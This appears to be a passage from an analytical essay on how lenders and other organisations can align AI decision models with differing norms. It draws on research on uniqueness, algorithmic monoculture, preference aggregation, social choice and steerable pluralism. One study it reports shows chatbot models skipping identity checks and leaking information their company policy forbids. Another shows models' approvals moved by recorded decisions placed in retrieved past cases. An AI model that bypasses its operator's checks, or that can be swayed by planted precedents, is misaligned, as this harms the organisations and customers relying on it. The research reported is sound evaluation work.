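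In *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”*, Horowitz argues that balancing William James's two goals, believing truths and avoiding errors, in different ways does not justify different credences on the same evidence, although it may appear to. It would not, for example, justify a bold forecaster in putting a candidate's chance of victory at 0.7 and a cautious one in putting it at 0.6. On the standard account, a rational person holds the credence she expects to be most accurate. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.7 chance of repayment and inaccuracy carries a penalty equal to the squared distance from the truth. The expected penalty for a credence $c$ is $0.7(1-c)^2 + 0.3c^2$, which is lowest at 0.7. A logarithmic penalty is far more severe for confident mistakes, but its expected value, $-0.7\log c - 0.3\log(1-c)$, is also lowest at 0.7. A cautious lender should therefore require a higher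 probability of repayment before it lends, rather than lower its estimate of that probability.

Permissivists have a better argument when they appeal to starting assumptions. Suppose two lenders both see ten loans to freelancers, of which two default. One had no prior view and now estimates the default rate at 25%. The other started with an estimate of 10%, held as firmly as if it had already seen 2 defaults in 20 loans, and now estimates 13%. If both use a cut-off of 20%, the first refuses freelancers and the second accepts them. After 1,000 loans and 150 defaults, both estimate about 15% and accept freelancers.

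A defender of uniqueness would ask where the second lender's confidence came from. If it came from lending to similar people, the lenders had different evidence, and uniqueness allows them to reach different conclusions. Schoenfield discusses Alvin Goldman's point that people rarely share all their evidence, but doubts that this explains every reasonable disagreement. For example, palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs have mostly read the same papers.

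The dispute over uniqueness remains open. Ross (2021) argues in *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness* that four of five proposed counterexamples fail and that a slight change to the thesis deals with the fifth. *New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* objects that permissivists look for counterexamples without explaining which cases are permissive and why. Lenders don't have to wait for a resolution, because the third premise holds even if uniqueness is true. Two lenders with identical beliefs can still differ legitimately over costs and permitted cues, and lenders with different customers have different evidence. If permissivism is true, lenders can legitimately differ somewhat more, mostly where data are scarce.

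### Decisions without an independent outcome

Whether a borrower repays a loan does not depend on what the lender thought, so the lender's judgement can be checked against the outcome. A court's ruling cannot be checked this way, because no later event reveals whether a trial was really unfair, and the court's own decision settles the matter in law.

This affects what "accuracy" means. In the court study, Weller and Barkett counted a model as accurate when it agreed with the court, so no model could have been more accurate than the court. In lending, a model can disagree with the bank about an applicant and turn out to be right.

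A court can still make mistakes. Critics may show that it ignored a precedent or contradicted itself, but they rely on legal reasons, not on an outcome. A model that assists the court should therefore be judged by the same reasons, and correlations with past verdicts are at best a rough guide to them.

Many organisations can check their decisions only against outcomes that are themselves judgments. A university, for example, can compare its admissions decisions with later ratings by its faculty, as in one of the studies that Dawes compared. If the faculty and the admissions committee share a prejudice, the check will confirm it. Bootstrapping gained 0.03 in the four tasks where Kaufmann and Wittmann classed the criterion as subjective and 0.08 in the 33 with an objective one, but four tasks are too few to establish a difference.

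A loan decision involves questions of both fact and value. Lenders can use repayment records to test the estimated probability of default, but not to decide how much a default should matter or whether it is fair to consider someone's age. An organisation can therefore align the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and its cut-off and permitted cues with the organisation's policy and the law.

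### The cost of uniform decisions

Varied norms may also help by preventing every organisation from making the same mistakes about the same people. The opposite is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

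In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next candidate on a shared ranking that may be wrong. Its own evaluator would assess the remaining candidates independently and might notice someone the algorithm had underrated.

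Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 3, 2 and 1 to a firm, and rankings follow the Mallows model, one of those Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss. When a firm uses its own evaluators, each pair of candidates in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability, and the best candidate comes first 57% of the time. With the algorithm, each wrong pair multiplies the probability by 0.46, and the best candidate comes first 60% of the time. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does. Yet when both adopt it, the best candidate gets neither job 12.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% when both use their own evaluators, and the average combined value of the two hires falls from 4.48 to 4.47.

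The loss in this example is tiny, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives some reason to think losses are limited more widely. It proves a tight bound on the welfare lost when firms in a hiring market receive shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. It leaves other models of monoculture to future work.

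Average losses can be low even when some individuals are seriously harmed. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers. If they share a model, the same 10% are refused by all five. If their errors are independent, only one good borrower in 100,000 is. However, independent errors also help bad borrowers get loans. If each lender wrongly approves 10% of them, 10% get a loan when the lenders share a model, and 41% get at least one when the errors are independent. Whether lenders should use different models therefore depends partly on how much a bad loan harms the lender and the borrower.

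Using models from different companies does not make errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and if the link with accuracy still holds, today's stronger models may make even more similar mistakes.

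Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 language models rated real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms had picked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview, but when each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

This comparison overstates the problem if readers assume all 20% were rejected by mistake. Twenty firms with perfect judgment would all pick the same 25% of applicants and reject everyone else. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusion is acceptable and that their rate ignores how well applicants fit the job. They also found benefits when firms used similar models. In a further simulation where each firm could hire only one person, firms made the best hires with the most recent models, even though these models' errors were more correlated than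 those of randomly chosen models. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked more when all firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. Applying to 30 firms instead of one also made less difference, making someone about twice as likely to find a job when all firms used the same model, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

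The firms in these simulations don't tell the models how to weigh the evidence. If each firm could make a model follow its own norm, the firms' decisions might differ more, even if they all used the same model. But each firm has little incentive to preserve variety. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, both firms adopt the algorithm because each gains by doing so, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. Audits of one firm at a time would not reveal this. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied what happens when several firms share one.

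## Merging several norms into one

When several parties each have a legitimate norm, an organisation can try to merge the norms instead of choosing one. The fourth premise of the argument against a single target is that merging loses what matters. How much it loses depends on what the parties disagree about and the merging method.

### Averaging the weights

Lender A gives income and savings weights of (2, 1), and Lender B gives them (1, 2). The average, (1.5, 1.5), weights the two cues equally, which neither lender does. If the cues are uncorrelated and normally distributed, the averaged norm gives a different decision from each lender on about 10% of applicants. For example, an applicant might have income one standard deviation above average and savings 1.5 below. Lender A would approve her with a score of +0.5, but the averaged norm would refuse her with a score of −0.75.

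As with the savings bank's two branches, no single norm could produce fewer contradictions in total. Averaging splits the contradictions evenly, which may be fair, but neither lender gets a model that decides as that lender would.

The even split also depends on the scale of the weights. If Lender B's weights were (3, 6), it would make the same decisions, because its cut-off is zero. The average would then be (2.5, 3.5), which contradicts Lender A on about 15% of applicants and Lender B on 5%. In a logistic regression, a lender that follows its rule more strictly gets larger weights, so averaging the raw weights favours the more consistent lender. An analyst can first rescale the two weight vectors to the same length, but that is also a decision about how much each lender should count.

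When norms are averaged, weights with opposite signs cancel out. Suppose a lender that specialises in newcomers gives a short credit history a weight of +2, and a traditional lender gives it −2. Its weight in the averaged norm is zero, although both lenders consider credit history important.

### Majorities in pooled feedback

Developers also merge norms when they pool many raters' preferences, and tuning can make the result far more one-sided than the ratings were. Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, set out the usual objective. Tuning maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the original model gives answers A and B equally often, a perfectly tuned model gives them in the ratio

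$$e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta} : 1$$

When 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A's reward 0.41 above B's. With $\beta = 1$, the model gives answer A 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, it gives answer A 98% of the time, so users rarely see the answer that 40 of the raters preferred. Researchers call the extreme case "preference collapse".

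Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how much it matters who the raters are and how their disagreements are handled. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same answer disagreed in 85% of cases. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants.

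Ali and colleagues then trained seven small and medium-sized models separately on feedback from different groups, with the same number of ratings from each. Models trained on liberal raters' feedback scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback, and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' feedback was 4.7 points. On toxicity, models trained on women's feedback scored 3.4 points better than those trained on men's.

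Members of the same group disagree about what is toxic, so a group doesn't have a single norm that a model could learn. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The groups scored between 0.33 and 0.44. A model trained only on women's ratings therefore still merges many conflicting judgments.

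In another experiment, Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement between raters: keeping every rating, taking a majority vote, using only unanimous cases, using the first rater's answer, and averaging the ratings and rounding the result. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. Part of this gain may come from having more data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 answers to vote on. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents its raters more fairly. But a developer who uses a majority vote to clean a dataset is making a decision, perhaps without realising it, about how the model will behave.

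### Merging beliefs and values

Economists have studied merging at a more basic level, by trying to combine the beliefs and values behind each party's decisions. In the standard theory, a party gives each possible event a probability and each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. It then chooses the option with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. A merged decision-maker should presumably work the same way. It should also prefer one option to another whenever every party does, a requirement economists call the Pareto principle.

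Both requirements are easy to meet when the parties differ in their values or their beliefs but not both. If only their values differ, the merged decision-maker can add up their utilities with fixed weights, as the economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955. If only their beliefs differ, it can average their probabilities.

Parties that differ in both cannot in general be merged this way. Hylland and Zeckhauser showed this in 1979 and Philippe Mongin in 1995 and 1998, according to Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, gives a version for two parties that rests on four assumptions:

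- both parties and the merged decision-maker maximise expected utility;
- the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on which event produced it;
- the parties assign different probabilities;
- their utilities are not just rescaled versions of each other.

Under these assumptions, a merged decision-maker that respects unanimous preferences must copy one party's probabilities and utilities and ignore the other's. A stricter form of unanimity also requires it to follow one party's preference when the other is indifferent. No merged decision-maker can satisfy this condition, even by copying one party. Similar results hold for larger groups whose members differ enough from one another.

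For example, suppose two partners who count equally own a lender, and one gives a 0.8 probability to interest rates rising while the other gives 0.4. To respect unanimity, the merged decision-maker has to maximise a weighted sum of their expected utilities. For outcomes that follow a rise, the first partner's utility has a weight of 0.8 and the second's has 0.4, a ratio of 2 to 1. For outcomes that follow no rise, the weights are 0.2 and 0.6, a ratio of 1 to 3. The merged decision-maker would therefore judge the same outcome mainly by the first partner's values if rates rose and mainly by the second's if they didn't. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser uses one set of values in both cases, which the partners can achieve only by giving one of them a weight of zero.

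Mongin considers dropping the second assumption, which is often unrealistic in insurance, where a payment may be worth more or less depending on whether the policyholder is alive. If utilities can depend on events without restriction, the weighted sum works, but nobody can then tell from a party's preferences what probabilities it assigns. This makes it hard to say that the merged decision-maker has beliefs at all. Mongin finds that adding enough structure to recover the probabilities brings back limited versions of the impossibility.

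Allowing the parties to be unsure of their probabilities helps only a little. Suppose one lender thinks the default rate lies between 10% and 14% and another thinks it lies between 12% and 18%. If the merged decision-maker may leave some options unranked, it can use the overlap, 12% to 14%, and take both lenders into account. But suppose the first lender finds 12% most plausible and the second finds 13% most plausible. Nakamura proves that the merged decision-maker must then ignore one of them, however plausible each finds the other's figure. It can take everyone into account only if there is at least one probability distribution that all parties consider most plausible.

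An organisation should therefore find out what its teams disagree about before it merges their norms. If the branch staff and the risk department expect the same default rates but disagree about how bad a default is, a weighted sum of their values preserves everything they agree on. The fourth premise is best supported where the teams disagree about both the default rates and how bad a default is.

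### Unanimity for incompatible reasons

Unanimous preferences may not always deserve respect. Suppose two partners consider a venture whose profits depend on which of two technical standards a regulator adopts. Each standard favours a different partner, who gains 1 if it is adopted and loses 2 if the other is. Each partner gives a 0.9 probability to the standard that favours her, so she expects $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.7$ and wants to go ahead. If they averaged their beliefs, each standard would have a probability of 0.5 and each partner would expect $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 2 = -0.5$. Whichever standard the regulator adopts, one partner gains 1 and the other loses 2, so together they are certain to lose 1.

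Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where partners agree on what to do for reasons that cannot both be right. He argued that such agreement shouldn't bind anyone who decides on their behalf. Other economists have proposed weaker unanimity conditions that make merging possible again.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that a unanimous preference should count only when the parties agree on the probabilities of the events that matter to the choice. A merged decision-maker that follows this rule can average both the parties' probabilities and their utilities. It could also reject the partners' venture, because they disagree about the regulator.

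Marcus Pivato would count only unanimous preferences that persist as the parties update their beliefs on new evidence. The partners' agreement would end once the regulator's intentions became clear, because one partner would want to withdraw. Pivato's condition implies that the merged utility is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, but leaves the merged beliefs almost unrestricted.

Franz Dietrich added a requirement that the merged decision-maker learn properly from evidence. Averaging probabilities doesn't meet it, because the result depends on whether the averaging happens before or after updating. Suppose one lender gives a recession a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.4, and a report arrives that is four times as likely if a recession is coming than if not. Averaging first and then updating on the report gives 0.86, while updating first and then averaging gives 0.83. Dietrich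 instead adds utilities and takes a geometric average of beliefs. In this example, that means multiplying the two lenders' odds and taking the square root, which gives a probability of 0.87 in either order.

All of these proposals allow a merged system to reject a deal that every party wants. Partners risking their own money could reasonably object that people trade shares every day because they disagree about a company's prospects. The case for overruling the parties is stronger inside an organisation. If two departments of a bank made the partners' bet with each other, the bank would own both sides and be certain to lose 1.

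### Giving more priority to the better predictor

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) kept the unanimity condition and gave up fixed weights instead. They asked what policy an AI system should follow if it acts for several principals with different beliefs and the policy has to be efficient. A policy is efficient if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, judged by each principal's own beliefs.

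In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities could not give both of them an expected 27. It would always give Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight were below one third, always cut the cake in half if her weight were between one third and two thirds, and always give Alice the whole cake if her weight were above two thirds.

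Critch's theorem describes every efficient policy. After observing $o$, the system chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$w_1\,P_1(o)\,E_1(a) + w_2\,P_2(o)\,E_2(a)$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the principals' initial priorities, and $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ are the probabilities they gave in advance to what the system has observed. $E_1(a)$ and $E_2(a)$ are the utilities each principal would expect from the action after updating its own beliefs on the observation. The system keeps the principals' beliefs separate, judging what is good for each by that principal's own beliefs, and shifts priority towards whichever principal better predicted the observation.

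Suppose the lender's two partners start with priorities of 1 to 1, and one gives a probability of 0.8 to rates rising while the other gives 0.4. If rates rise, their priorities become $1 \times 0.8$ to $1 \times 0.4$, or 2 to 1. If rates don't rise, their priorities become 0.2 to 0.6, or 1 to 3. These same ratios prevented the partners from merging into an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

Small differences in prediction can quickly produce large differences in priority. Suppose two lenders share a model and start with equal priority. One expects 95% of borrowers in a new market to repay, and the other expects 85%. If 95 of the first 100 borrowers repay, the priorities shift to about 160 to 1 in favour of the first lender. Because its forecast for one market was off by ten percentage points, the second lender loses almost all its influence over the model, including over how gently the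 model treats borrowers who fall behind on payments.

Both lenders might accept this rule at the start, because each expects to predict better than the other. Critch and Russell recognise that this acceptance may not last. They say that more successful negotiations depend on the principals remaining willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled. The lender that lost those bets would have good reason to leave. Two companies might prevent that with an enforceable contract, but a department that lost its influence could ask management to restore it.

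The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. Two lenders whose forecasts differed by ten points would more likely compare records, and might then have no disagreement left to bet on. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical and suggest developing ways for principals to share information before relying on the theorem.

Alice and Bob's agreement is also spurious in Mongin's sense. Giving one of them the whole cake cuts their combined utility from 40 to 30, whatever the cake's colour. If both held the average of their beliefs, 0.5, each would expect a utility of 15, less than the 20 from sharing. Anyone who thinks the two partners should abandon their venture has the same reason to favour cutting the cake in half.

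Forecasting ability is also a poor reason to give someone's values more weight. A bank's compliance office may predict defaults badly and still be right about discrimination. The bank could use forecasting records to decide whose probabilities to trust, and leave the weights on its departments' values unchanged. The bank would then sometimes reject a bet that all its departments wanted, which is probably an advantage for a bank.

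### Using social choice theory

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision. Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that it should guide AI alignment when human feedback conflicts. Developers already have to decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it. Theorists have spent decades working out the consequences of different methods, so developers can choose one for its known properties.

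Their case is stronger because developers already use a voting rule, often without knowing it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback implicitly follows the Borda rule, according to research cited by Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. Under this rule, an option gets a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose 100 raters rank three answers to a loan application:

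| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Full loan | Smaller loan | Refusal |
| 40 | Smaller loan | Refusal | Full loan |

The smaller loan wins with 140 points, against 120 for the full loan and 40 for refusal, even though 60 of the 100 raters prefer the full loan to the smaller one. If the developer had not asked about refusal, the full loan would have won by 60 to 40. Pooled feedback therefore doesn't always favour the majority, and the result can depend on which answers the developer includes. The smaller loan may well be a good compromise, but a lender would probably want to choose it knowingly.

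Fitting a reward model can even violate unanimity. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) constructs a case in which two voters both rank one option above another, but the best-fitting reward function does not. This can happen when the function must come from a limited family, such as polynomials up to a certain degree, and so cannot score each option independently.

Social choice theory doesn't identify one correct rule, and some of its standard requirements may not suit AI systems. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) questions anonymity, the requirement to treat all participants alike, because an AI system may affect some stakeholders more than others. For example, a loan applicant has more at stake in her application than the bank's marketing department. The paper keeps the requirement that people must not end up worse off for stating their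 preferences. It also notes that an efficient outcome can be ideal for one stakeholder and terrible for everyone else.

A system could try to avoid choosing a rule by keeping every option that no other option beats for all parties. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that this only postpones the problem. To act, the system must still pick one of the remaining options by weighting the parties' values, breaking the tie arbitrarily or asking a person. A lender could ask a person about a few difficult files, but not about every application on which its departments disagree.

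### Whether one system can be fair to everyone

Habib and colleagues define universal moral alignment as taking only actions that every stakeholder group accepts. They argue that no policy can achieve this if each group is consistent, the groups disagree about at least one action, and the system can't escape by refusing to act.

These assumptions are too weak for that conclusion. Suppose the savings bank would accept a full loan or a smaller one, and the online lender would accept the smaller loan or a refusal. They disagree about the full loan, but the smaller loan satisfies both. The conclusion follows only if no action is acceptable to everyone, and then it is true almost by definition.

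Habib and colleagues also consider groups that each accept only their own favourite action. They say that a system maximising overall welfare would then choose among the actions with equal probability and fail every group. But each action satisfies exactly one group, so total welfare is the same however the system distributes its choices, and maximising it doesn't require an even split.

Their most useful result allows for degrees of acceptance. Suppose each group gives its favourite action a score of 1 and every other group's favourite a score of $\epsilon$, and needs an average score of at least $\tau$. A system that divides its choices evenly among $N$ groups fails all of them when

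$$N > \frac{1-\epsilon}{\tau-\epsilon}$$

If each group values another group's choice at $\epsilon = 0.4$ and needs an average of $\tau = 0.6$ to be satisfied, the system can satisfy three groups. With four, each gets an average of 0.55, so none is satisfied. Merging norms this way works for a few groups that tolerate one another's choices, but fails as the number of groups grows.

*Unified AI alignment is impossible*, a 2026 manuscript by Henselmans, Libert, Pier van Gosliga and Zwart, makes a stronger claim. Libert and colleagues summarise its conclusion as saying that a single system cannot be fairly aligned with multiple stakeholders. They connect it with paradoxes like the one the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen proved that no rule can simultaneously handle every combination of preferences, respect unanimity, and give each person the final say over at least one personal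 choice.

Suppose the savings bank and the online lender use one system to decide which of them, if either, lends to a casino. The savings bank would prefer that neither did, but if one must, it would rather make the loan itself, on strict terms. The online lender wants the casino to have the money but would rather the savings bank took the risk.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
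|---|---|---|---|
| Savings bank | Nobody lends | Savings bank lends | Online lender lends |
| Online lender | Savings bank lends | Online lender lends | Nobody lends |

Each lender has the final say over its own lending. The system can't have the savings bank lend, because the bank would rather nobody lent. It can't leave the casino without a loan, because the online lender would rather make one. And it can't have the online lender make the loan, because both lenders would prefer the savings bank to make it. Every outcome therefore violates either unanimity or one lender's authority.

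Libert and colleagues point out that no such paradox can arise when all stakeholders prefer the same option and every relevant authority permits it. They tested nine models on such cases and found that a model can still fail to choose the agreed option. In one scenario, a financial company's assistant had to decide whether to explain a data policy itself or send the customer a link. The legal team had warned of errors in the internal documents, and the customer had asked for the link. GPT-5.4 sent the link every time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only about seven times in ten and otherwise explained the policy itself.

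Sen's theorem is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the manuscript's. It shows only that no method works for every possible combination of preferences, and most loan applications involve no conflict like the one over the casino. The lenders can agree in advance whether authority or unanimity takes precedence when such a conflict arises.

The paradox would also arise if each lender had its own model. The savings bank's model would refuse the casino a loan, and the online lender's would approve it. The online lender would then make the loan, although both lenders would have preferred the savings bank to make it.

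## One model that adopts each organisation's norm

A model that averages the two lenders' weights will sometimes contradict both their policies. Steerable pluralism avoids this by having the model follow the norm of whichever lender it is working for. It is the most promising form of pluralism for organisations, because each gets a definite answer under its own norm.

An organisation first has to convey its norm to the model. It can write a policy, show the model past cases, or name the qualities it values and say how much of each it wants.

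### Written policies

Liu and colleagues tested written policies with their 30 imitation companies, in a framework called COPAL. Each model played a company's chatbot and was given that company's full policy, about 29 rules on average. The nine models mishandled 33.1% of the 900 requests, each of which involved at least two of those rules. When Liu and colleagues tested each rule in a request separately on five of the models, those models got 2–4% of the single-rule requests wrong, compared with 16–49% of the combined ones.

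The gap is too large to come from independent errors on each rule. At a rate of 2–4% per rule, such errors would affect only about 7–12% of requests with three rules. Request length doesn't explain the gap either, since the error rate was 29% for the shortest quarter of the combined requests and 31% for the longest.

Seven of the nine models did worst when a company allowed an answer only after a check. For example, a savings bank might let its chatbot tell customers what they still owe only after they prove their identity. When a request encouraged skipping such a check, the models got 55.2% wrong. Models often followed one half of a combined policy and broke the other, for example by giving forbidden information along with the permitted information.

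COPAL is designed to find difficult combinations, so the 33.1% is not a forecast for ordinary customers. When Liu and colleagues had a model write requests from the policies alone, two test models made errors on only 4.0% of them, compared with 31.9% of COPAL's requests. However, the automated judge missed 30% of the errors that human reviewers found and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct answers. If those rates hold throughout, the models actually mishandled about 44% of COPAL's requests. Requests involving more than one policy are also common in practice. They made up 47.6% of 1,000 cases from working chatbots and were about three times as error-prone as the rest.

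Approving loans is a different task from replying to customers, but it also involves many rules that apply at once, so a lender that checks its model one rule at a time could greatly overestimate how well the model follows its loan manual. Guidance that describes estimated weights in words also had mixed results, helping several models with the court's cases but hardly any with the bank's.

### Past cases

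A lender whose norm is mostly unwritten could instead show the model similar past files, along with the decisions. Chen and Zhang (2025) found that past decisions guided new ones better than general rules did in most of the online communities they studied. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and examines whether a past case affects a model through its facts or through its recorded decision.

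They wrote refund, warranty and claim requests under paraphrases of nine public policies from organisations such as Airbnb and Apple. They kept 65 requests that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. The model then decided each request alongside three near-copies of it that had recorded decisions. Changing only those recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised its approval rate by 39.1 percentage points.

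In one request, a guest wants money back because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the request three times out of six when given no past cases. It never approved it when given three weaker complaints marked as denied, and always did when the same three were marked as approved.

The facts of the cases had the opposite effect. With no decisions shown, DeepSeek approved the hot-water request every time alongside weaker complaints and never alongside stronger ones, such as a flat with no running water at all. Yao and colleagues could not tell whether the stronger cases raised DeepSeek's standard for a refund or helped it work out what the hot-water request lacked.

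They repeated the experiment with six other models. The table gives the change in approval rate, in percentage points:

| Model | Marking the past cases "approve" instead of "deny" | Showing stronger instead of weaker cases, unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | no clear effect | −19.0 |
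| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | no clear effect | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | no clear effect | −27.2 |

Opus and Sol, the largest Claude and GPT models, did not move towards the recorded decisions. With a second set of near-copies, Sol moved 7.9 points away from those decisions. The facts affected all six Claude and GPT models with both sets, by 13 to 41 points.

Yao and colleagues told the models to apply the written criteria, and many of the recorded decisions contradicted the facts, so the larger models were right to ignore them. A model that does this protects a lender from errors in its own records. But a lender may want the model to learn an unwritten norm from past cases, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same model could do that if asked.

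A warning alone does not protect smaller models enough. When Yao and colleagues told DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide, the effect fell from 39.0 to 21.8 points. When the past cases resembled a different request under the same policy, the effect was 6.3 points, which is not clearly different from zero. In a more realistic test, where a keyword search chose the cases from a store, reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approvals 24.9 points towards the wrong decisions.

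Accurate records can also mislead a model. Three people judged 40 of the requests from the written policies alone. Giving the models correctly marked cases from the store, rather than no cases, lowered Opus's agreement with these people by 19.7 points and Sol's by 15.4 points. Few policies settled these close calls directly, so the human answers are debatable. A lender that adds past files to a prompt as background should still check whether they change its model's decisions.

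### Named attributes

An organisation can also describe its norm as a profile of attributes. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) applies this to medical triage, where staff decide whom to treat first. Its dataset has 62 scenarios covering six attributes: following protocol, fairness, avoiding risk, continuing care for current patients, moral desert (favouring patients who have behaved better) and utilitarianism (doing the most good overall). Each scenario offers choices that express a high or a low level of an attribute.

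Hu and colleagues defined the attribute in the prompt and told the model whether to decide with a high or a low level of it. They scored each model on both, so a model that ignored the instruction would average 50%. The best of their four models, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, reached 79.6% for high levels and 76.1% for low ones. They then collected five answers under each instruction and chose the answer that appeared most often under the desired instruction relative to the other, which raised these figures to 83.0% and 86.4%. Falcon, another of the models, hardly improved with either method.

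The same research group later built ALIGN, a software system for comparing such methods (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025). In one example from the paper, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. A model with no instructions treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are worse. When told to value moral desert highly, it treats the other person first.

Prompts like this raised four newer models' accuracy on the triage scenarios from about 50% to 66–75%. Prompts that named a demographic group worked much less well. When Ravichandran and colleagues asked the same models to answer opinion surveys as people of a given region, education or income would, average accuracy rose by 0.2 to 6.8 points. Specifying an income of at least $100,000 lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 70.0% to 56.4%. A lender should therefore define caution in the prompt instead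 of asking the model to act like a cautious lender.

The triage results come from a favourable set-up. The scenario writers made the link between each choice and its attribute obvious to people, whereas real loan files are less clear. Only three scenarios cover protocol.

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, took the final choice away from the language model. In their method, few-shot comparative regression, the model sees five scored examples and rates every option on each attribute. A formula then picks the option whose ratings lie closest to the organisation's profile. Suppose a model rates three responses to a loan application for caution and for loyalty to customers. The savings bank wants 0.3 for caution and 0.9 for loyalty, and the online lender wants 0.9 and 0.2:

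| Response | Caution | Loyalty | Distance from savings bank's profile | Distance from online lender's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Smaller loan | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Refusal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The savings bank's customer gets the full loan and the online lender's customer is refused, although both decisions rest on the same ratings. A similar division of labour settled the dispute over the Denver police's bullets, where experts rated the options and others set the weights. Separating ratings from weights also lets the lender inspect every rating behind a decision.

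Adams and colleagues tested the method on moral questions and on preferences between chatbot answers, where guessing would be right about half the time. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, it chose correctly 58.9% of the time on the moral questions and 68.4% on the preferences. Describing the profile in the prompt and letting the model choose gave 54.8% and 57.2%. Models that chose for themselves also favoured options high in every attribute, such as the most caring or the most helpful, and did poorly when the profile specified low levels. The formula largely removed this bias, but 58.9% is still far too low for a lender to rely on.

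The ratings are another weak point. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) asked several models to score how strongly a text supported or opposed a value. The models disagreed on whether the text supported or opposed the value for 48% of texts when they gave direct scores, and for 29% when they ranked texts against each other. A lender that changes models may have to adjust its profile to keep the same norm.

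### Moving and moving closer

A model that changes its answers on request hasn't necessarily adopted the norm. Wu and Bodhwani separate movement from fidelity by comparing the model with independent evidence of the target, before and after the instruction:

$$\text{gain} = d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{after}}$$

Here $d_{\text{before}}$ is the distance between the model's answers without an instruction and the answers of the people whose perspective it should adopt. The distance after the model is told to adopt that perspective is $d_{\text{after}}$. A positive gain means the instruction brought the model's answers closer to those people's answers.

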